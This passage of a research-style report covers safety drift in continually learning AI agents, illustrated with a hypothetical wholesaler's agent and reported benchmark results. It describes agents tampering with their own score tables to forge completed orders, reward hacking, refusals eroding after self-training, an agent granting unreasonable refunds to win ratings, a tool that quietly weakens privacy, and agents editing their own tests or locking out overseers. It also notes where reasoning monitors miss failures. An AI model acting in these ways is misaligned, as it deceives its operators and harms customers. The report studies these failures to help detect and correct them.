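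The most important limitation is that a correlation describes only the behaviour in the records, while an agent trained on the objective will look for behaviour outside them. The reward model that gave a point for every fact in a reply agreed perfectly with customers' interests on replies of up to four facts, but failed at twelve. If the wholesaler scored last year's staff and software in this way, a poor correlation would be a reason to drop a candidate objective, but a good one would only justify moving the candidate to the next test.

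### Noise, tampering and freezing

In *Minecraft*, the random agent had the highest information gain, probably because moving the camera at random produces many different images. The estimator counts every new transition between images as knowledge. This is reasonable in games where most actions have one possible result, but it would also raise the score of an agent that watches static. The designer should therefore test for this noisy-television problem directly.

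Suppose the designer adds two folders to the test copy of the wholesaler's system. One generates new random digits each time the agent opens it, and the other holds 100,000 random numbers that never change. A surprise-seeker will keep returning to the first folder, while a good information-seeker will soon leave it but may read all of the second. Some early interest in either is harmless. If the agent spends 50 of its first 1,000 actions on the folders and only one of its last 1,000, it has lost interest. If it spends about 300 of every 1,000 actions on them throughout the test, the objective favours useless data.

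The second test gives the agent a way to tamper with its signal. In the copy, the agent can edit the table the software uses to calculate the agent's score, but it can't edit a separate log of what left the warehouse. If the table shows 60 completed orders and the log shows 45, the agent may have forged 15. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since an agent that passes may not have found the opening or may have recognised the test. Such tampering resembles the delusion box on a smaller scale. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* thought it likely in continual learners, given how often current models already hack their rewards. The reply was that a continual learner need not have access to its own reward mechanism, though learning on the job makes such access more likely.

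The third test is to compare the agent with a copy that has learning frozen. Both do the same tasks in the same order, but only one updates its weights or notes. If they do equally well, the objective is not teaching the agent anything useful. Learning can even make the agent worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) ran 27 pairs of task streams in which an agent repaired code and stored the skills it acquired. An agent that kept separate skills for each family of tasks scored on average 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated, because instructions from one kind of task interfered with others.

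### How benchmarks measure learning

The freezing test is also the basis of Continual Learning Bench, the set of task sequences that includes the database of product reviews. Asawa and colleagues run each system once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on every question. If $\bar r_{\text{exp}}$ is its average reward with experience, $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ its average without, and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average, then

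$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{exp}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. A strong system that scores 0.80 both times has a gain of zero. Comparing scores with and without experience separates learning from ability the model already had, which a rising score alone can't do when later questions are easier.

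The benchmark reports reward as well, measured from the level that GPT-5.4 reaches without experience.

| System | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| GPT-5.4 with its full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with its full history | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
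| GPT-5.4 with ACE, a playbook it updates after each question | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The fourth system learned a fair amount from a poor start, so a buyer who looked only at gain would overrate it. The order of the top two is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. Systems clearly learned to forecast sales and to map radio channels, but none learned much from a series of medical studies, apparently because of misleading correlations. All these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

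Asawa and colleagues split gain into two parts, stability and plasticity, at the points where the environment changes. Stability is the gain on the first question after a change, when the system has only its older knowledge. Plasticity, which here describes the whole system and not just its network, is the gain on the questions that follow. For the wholesaler, stability would show how much of the agent's experience still helped on the morning after the tables were renamed, and plasticity would show how fast the agent recovered. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so it had to learn again after each change.

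The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled sequences, built so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee any reuse. Across coding, research and language tasks, the ordinary sequences hardly distinguished one memory design from another, while the controlled ones did so more clearly. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. A company that tested an agent on unrelated jobs could therefore wrongly conclude that all memory designs are equally good.

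Two other common shortcuts have similar weaknesses. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that many tests measure whether an agent can recall its past, but not whether its memories improve its later work. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, object that most reported gains come from improving an agent once against a fixed test, which is not how a deployed agent learns. Repeated updates can change the result. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares memories that a model builds from all its experience at once with memories that it revises batch by batch, and reports that useful memories become faulty with continual revision.

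In all these benchmarks, the testers supply the reward and the agent is supposed to earn more of it. An agent could make solid gains every month while also learning to mislead customers.

### The agent in use is no longer the agent that passed

Developers can now test a model in thousands of automated scenarios before release. Until recently, their safety training was also the last thing to change the model, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls a last-mover advantage. A continual learner keeps changing after release. Testers could give it a large invented memory, but they would struggle to invent months of events that follow from one another as real ones do. They could instead test the agent at intervals during use, which costs more. Removing dangerous information from the original training data also protects less, because the agent may come across it at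 work. A hostile user could even supply that information in small pieces that each look harmless.

The first of the post's three pathways to goal drift is training by the job. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad habits, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work arrives. Jobs that last for weeks may also push it towards planning for distant results. The post supports this pathway mainly by analogy with people, but also with the experiment on the simulated student's homework. The experiments on self-changing agents, described below, provide more direct evidence.

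The second pathway is value systematisation, an idea proposed by Richard Ngo. An agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as a person with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian. The wholesaler's agent might start with separate rules about honesty, small customers and costs. When the rules conflict, it might decide that all three serve the company's long-run value, and from then on be honest only when honesty serves that value. Other possible triggers include developers asking the model to reflect on its values, situations in which people have no settled preference, and a change in the agent's basic picture of the world. A continual learner can save its conclusion, so one episode of reflection could affect everything it does later.

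This pathway has been argued for but not observed. One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post replies that agents will have the habit of questioning goals, because large tasks contain smaller goals that are useful to question. It concedes that the habit may not extend to the agent's highest goals, and that other researchers disagree about how likely this is.

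The third pathway is spread through shared memory. This has happened indirectly, when some chatbot personas persuaded users to post text online that recreates the same persona in other conversations. Direct spread between agents that share notes or weight updates remains a prediction. Alex Mallen argues that values aimed at long-term influence would spread most easily, because an agent that holds them has a motive to pass them on.

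Ordinary mistakes could spread in the same way. Suppose each copy of the wholesaler's agent has a 1% chance per week of writing a harmful note. If 20 copies share one set of notes, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them writes a harmful note in a given week, and the other 19 will then read it.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. In earlier research, a model deliberately trained on insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas. Shao and colleagues let their agents learn from ordinary work instead of giving them such examples.

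They first tested models that had trained with Absolute Zero on puzzles the models made themselves. Every model gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after training. In two longer runs of 200 steps, tested every ten steps, safety fell gradually, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One would expect this if any sustained update can wear away safety training stored in the same weights. However, several of these models were base models, which had received little safety training. There was stronger evidence from a separate agent that learned to operate a computer. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but did neither afterwards.

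Shao and colleagues found similar effects from changing the text around a frozen model. They asked two systems for harmful code. One was a coding agent that had spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and writing down the strategies that worked. The other had searched for the best arrangement of steps for solving programming problems.

| What had changed | Requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests that succeeded, before and after |
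|---|---|---|
| The agent's stored strategies | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| The arrangement of steps | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The second system, which seemed harmless, generated three solutions and chose the best. The one it chose tended to be the most detailed, so it favored a complete piece of malware over a harmless imitation.

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues closely resembles the wholesaler's problem with refunds. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and remembered their ratings, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. In 40 further cases with histories written by hand, seven leading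 models repeated what had succeeded before, against someone's real interests, 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories.

Shao and colleagues also found that, in 65.5% of cases on average, agents reused unsafe tools they had made, and that the best of six models refused only 7.3% of outside programs containing hidden malicious code. There is no earlier measurement to compare these figures with, so they show poor vetting rather than drift.

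An agent's answers before and after learning may differ by chance, so *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each learning agent with one that can't update itself. Both work as a personal assistant for a fictional user, whose 89 files include emails, calendars and health records. The learner may change its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not its weights. After a series of ordinary tasks, the testers switch learning off and give both agents new tasks, each of which the agent can complete safely.

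Das and colleagues used software that rewrote each task up to five times, looking for versions that a learning agent failed and its partner passed. Across three language models, the learners failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) and their partners failed none, but that zero is largely a result of the selection. Over every version the software tried, learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and their partners failed 833 (24.3%). These rates are a better guide to how much learning added to the failure rate, though the search may have exaggerated this difference too.

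In the selected cases, the learners also completed more tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), so a company that measured only completed work would have seen an improvement. Changes to tools led to the most failures, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for operating instructions and 37.1% for memory. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked to, rather than by default. Anyone reading the agent's later requests to use the tool would see nothing wrong.

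### Limits on updates and other remedies

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* regards drift as much more dangerous when updates are unbounded, meaning that the agent can move arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. A bound can give a real guarantee. If the January agent $\pi_0$ gives unsafe answers at rate $p$ on some set of tasks, and the current agent $\pi$ does so at rate $p'$, then

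$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the divergence is an average over the same tasks. With $p$ at 2%, an agent held to an average divergence of 0.023 bits can't exceed 5%.

That limit allows very little learning. Suppose that in January the agent answers "30 days" to questions about returns with probability 0.9 and "14 days" with probability 0.1, and that after July it should answer "14 days" with probability 0.95. This is a change of 2.9 bits on each such question. If returns make up 1% of the agent's work, this change alone averages 0.029 bits across all its work, which exceeds the limit. The limit restricts wanted and unwanted changes equally, so a designer has to accept a weaker guarantee or store most new knowledge elsewhere.

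Readable memories are the obvious place to store what the agent learns, because anyone who suspects a note can delete it and check whether the agent's behaviour recovers. How the agent uses its notes also matters. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the cases with histories written by hand, the same instruction lowered the unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both results were still much worse than with no memories. However, an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files can easily copy itself.

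Another check is to monitor the model's written reasoning. Das and colleagues trained a monitor on one model's reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. At those rates, if 50 of the wholesaler's next 1,000 answers were unsafe, the monitor would catch about 35 and also flag about 92 safe answers. Someone would have to review the flagged answers, or the company would have to block them all. The monitor caught about 90% of failures that came from instructions and memory but only 55% of those that came from tools, where the fault often lies in code that doesn't appear in the reasoning. The monitor also needs access to the reasoning, which some companies encrypt.

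Repeating safety training has helped only a little. Shao and colleagues briefly retrained a self-trained model for safety, and its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Specific warnings sometimes worked better. When the researchers told agents to assess outside programs for safety before adopting them, one model's rate of refusing malicious programs rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. But a warning about the step that chose the best of three solutions reduced the success rate of harmful requests only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

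The last remedy is rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. It works on weights as well as text, but it removes good lessons along with bad ones. If the wholesaler restores its March agent in October, the agent will again use the old table names. It may also repeat the mistake if it learns from the same experiences again, so somebody has to find and remove the cause first. Rollback can't recall messages that the agent has already sent.

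### How many test tasks are enough

Rollback also depends on noticing the problem. Suppose the wholesaler keeps a fixed set of test tasks, on which 2% of the agent's answers were unsafe in January, and the true rate has since risen to 5%. With $n$ tasks each time, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{n} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}.$$

With 400 tasks, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the expected rise of 3 points is 2.3 standard errors. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the rise is 1.2 standard errors. If the company raises an alarm at 2 standard errors, it will detect the rise about 62% of the time with 400 tasks and 20% of the time with 100. It would need about 800 tasks to detect it 90% of the time. Without any drift, weekly tests with this threshold would raise about one false alarm a year.

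Comparing answers task by task can show a change more clearly than comparing totals. Suppose 8 of 400 answers were unsafe in January and 20 are unsafe now, including answers to the same 8 tasks. Answers to twelve tasks have become unsafe and none have become safe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, this difference of 12 would be 3.5 standard errors from zero.

The company should run these tests on a copy with learning switched off, or the agent may learn the tests. Some tasks will also go out of date. After July, an answer that promises 30 days for returns is wrong, even though it is still marked correct on the January test. The schedule matters because drift can be slow, as in the self-trained models, or sudden, as with the refunds. A large yearly test could track slow drift but would miss a sudden change for months.

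| Failure | Visible sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The objective favours noise or useless facts | Interest in random data doesn't fade in the test copy | Change the objective before release |
| The agent tampers with its signal | Its score rises above a count that it can't edit | Stop learning, remove the access, and discard lessons from the false scores |
| Learning does nothing, or does harm | A frozen copy does as well or better | Switch learning off, or keep separate memories for different tasks |
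| The network can no longer learn | A fresh network trained on recent data predicts better | Reset little-used units |
| Old knowledge gets in the way | Gain falls after a change and stays low | Delete or date the old notes |
| Safety training wears away | Unsafe answers rise slowly on fixed tests | Restore an earlier version and tighten the limit on updates |
| One bad lesson takes hold | Unsafe answers jump between two tests | Find the note or tool responsible and remove it |
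| A lesson spreads between agents | Several copies show the same odd behaviour | Stop sharing and clean the common store |
| The company's priorities change | Scores look normal while staff or customers object | A person revises the objective and the tests |

### How much human checking can go

Software can monitor for most of these signs. If the wholesaler's agent gives 1,000 answers a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each one, checking everything would take 33 hours a day. Judging a monthly test of 800 tasks would take 27 hours. If a frozen model judges the 800 answers and a person reviews 80 of its verdicts, the human work falls to less than three hours a month.

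The small saving from removing those last three hours would not be worth what the company would lose. The frozen judge will go out of date like any other model of human judgement, and the company can detect this only by comparing the judge's verdicts with someone's current opinion. The tests also won't reflect a change in the managers' priorities in July unless a manager updates them.

More damage builds up when checks are further apart. If the share of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 5%, the agent gives 30 more unsafe answers a day. If the rise begins at a random time and the next check catches it, monthly checks allow about 450 extra unsafe answers on average, and yearly checks about 5,500. Even monthly checks come too late for harm that can't be undone, such as the loss of the order records.

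Correction also becomes impossible if the agent can edit its own tests, delete its saved versions or lock out the people who would restore them. The company can let the agent learn without labels, scores or assigned tasks, provided that someone else controls the tests, saved versions and access, and checks the test results often enough to act on them. If the agent works alone from January to December, the first useful correction would come a year late. Neither Shao nor Das and their colleagues tried to find out how often the results need checking.
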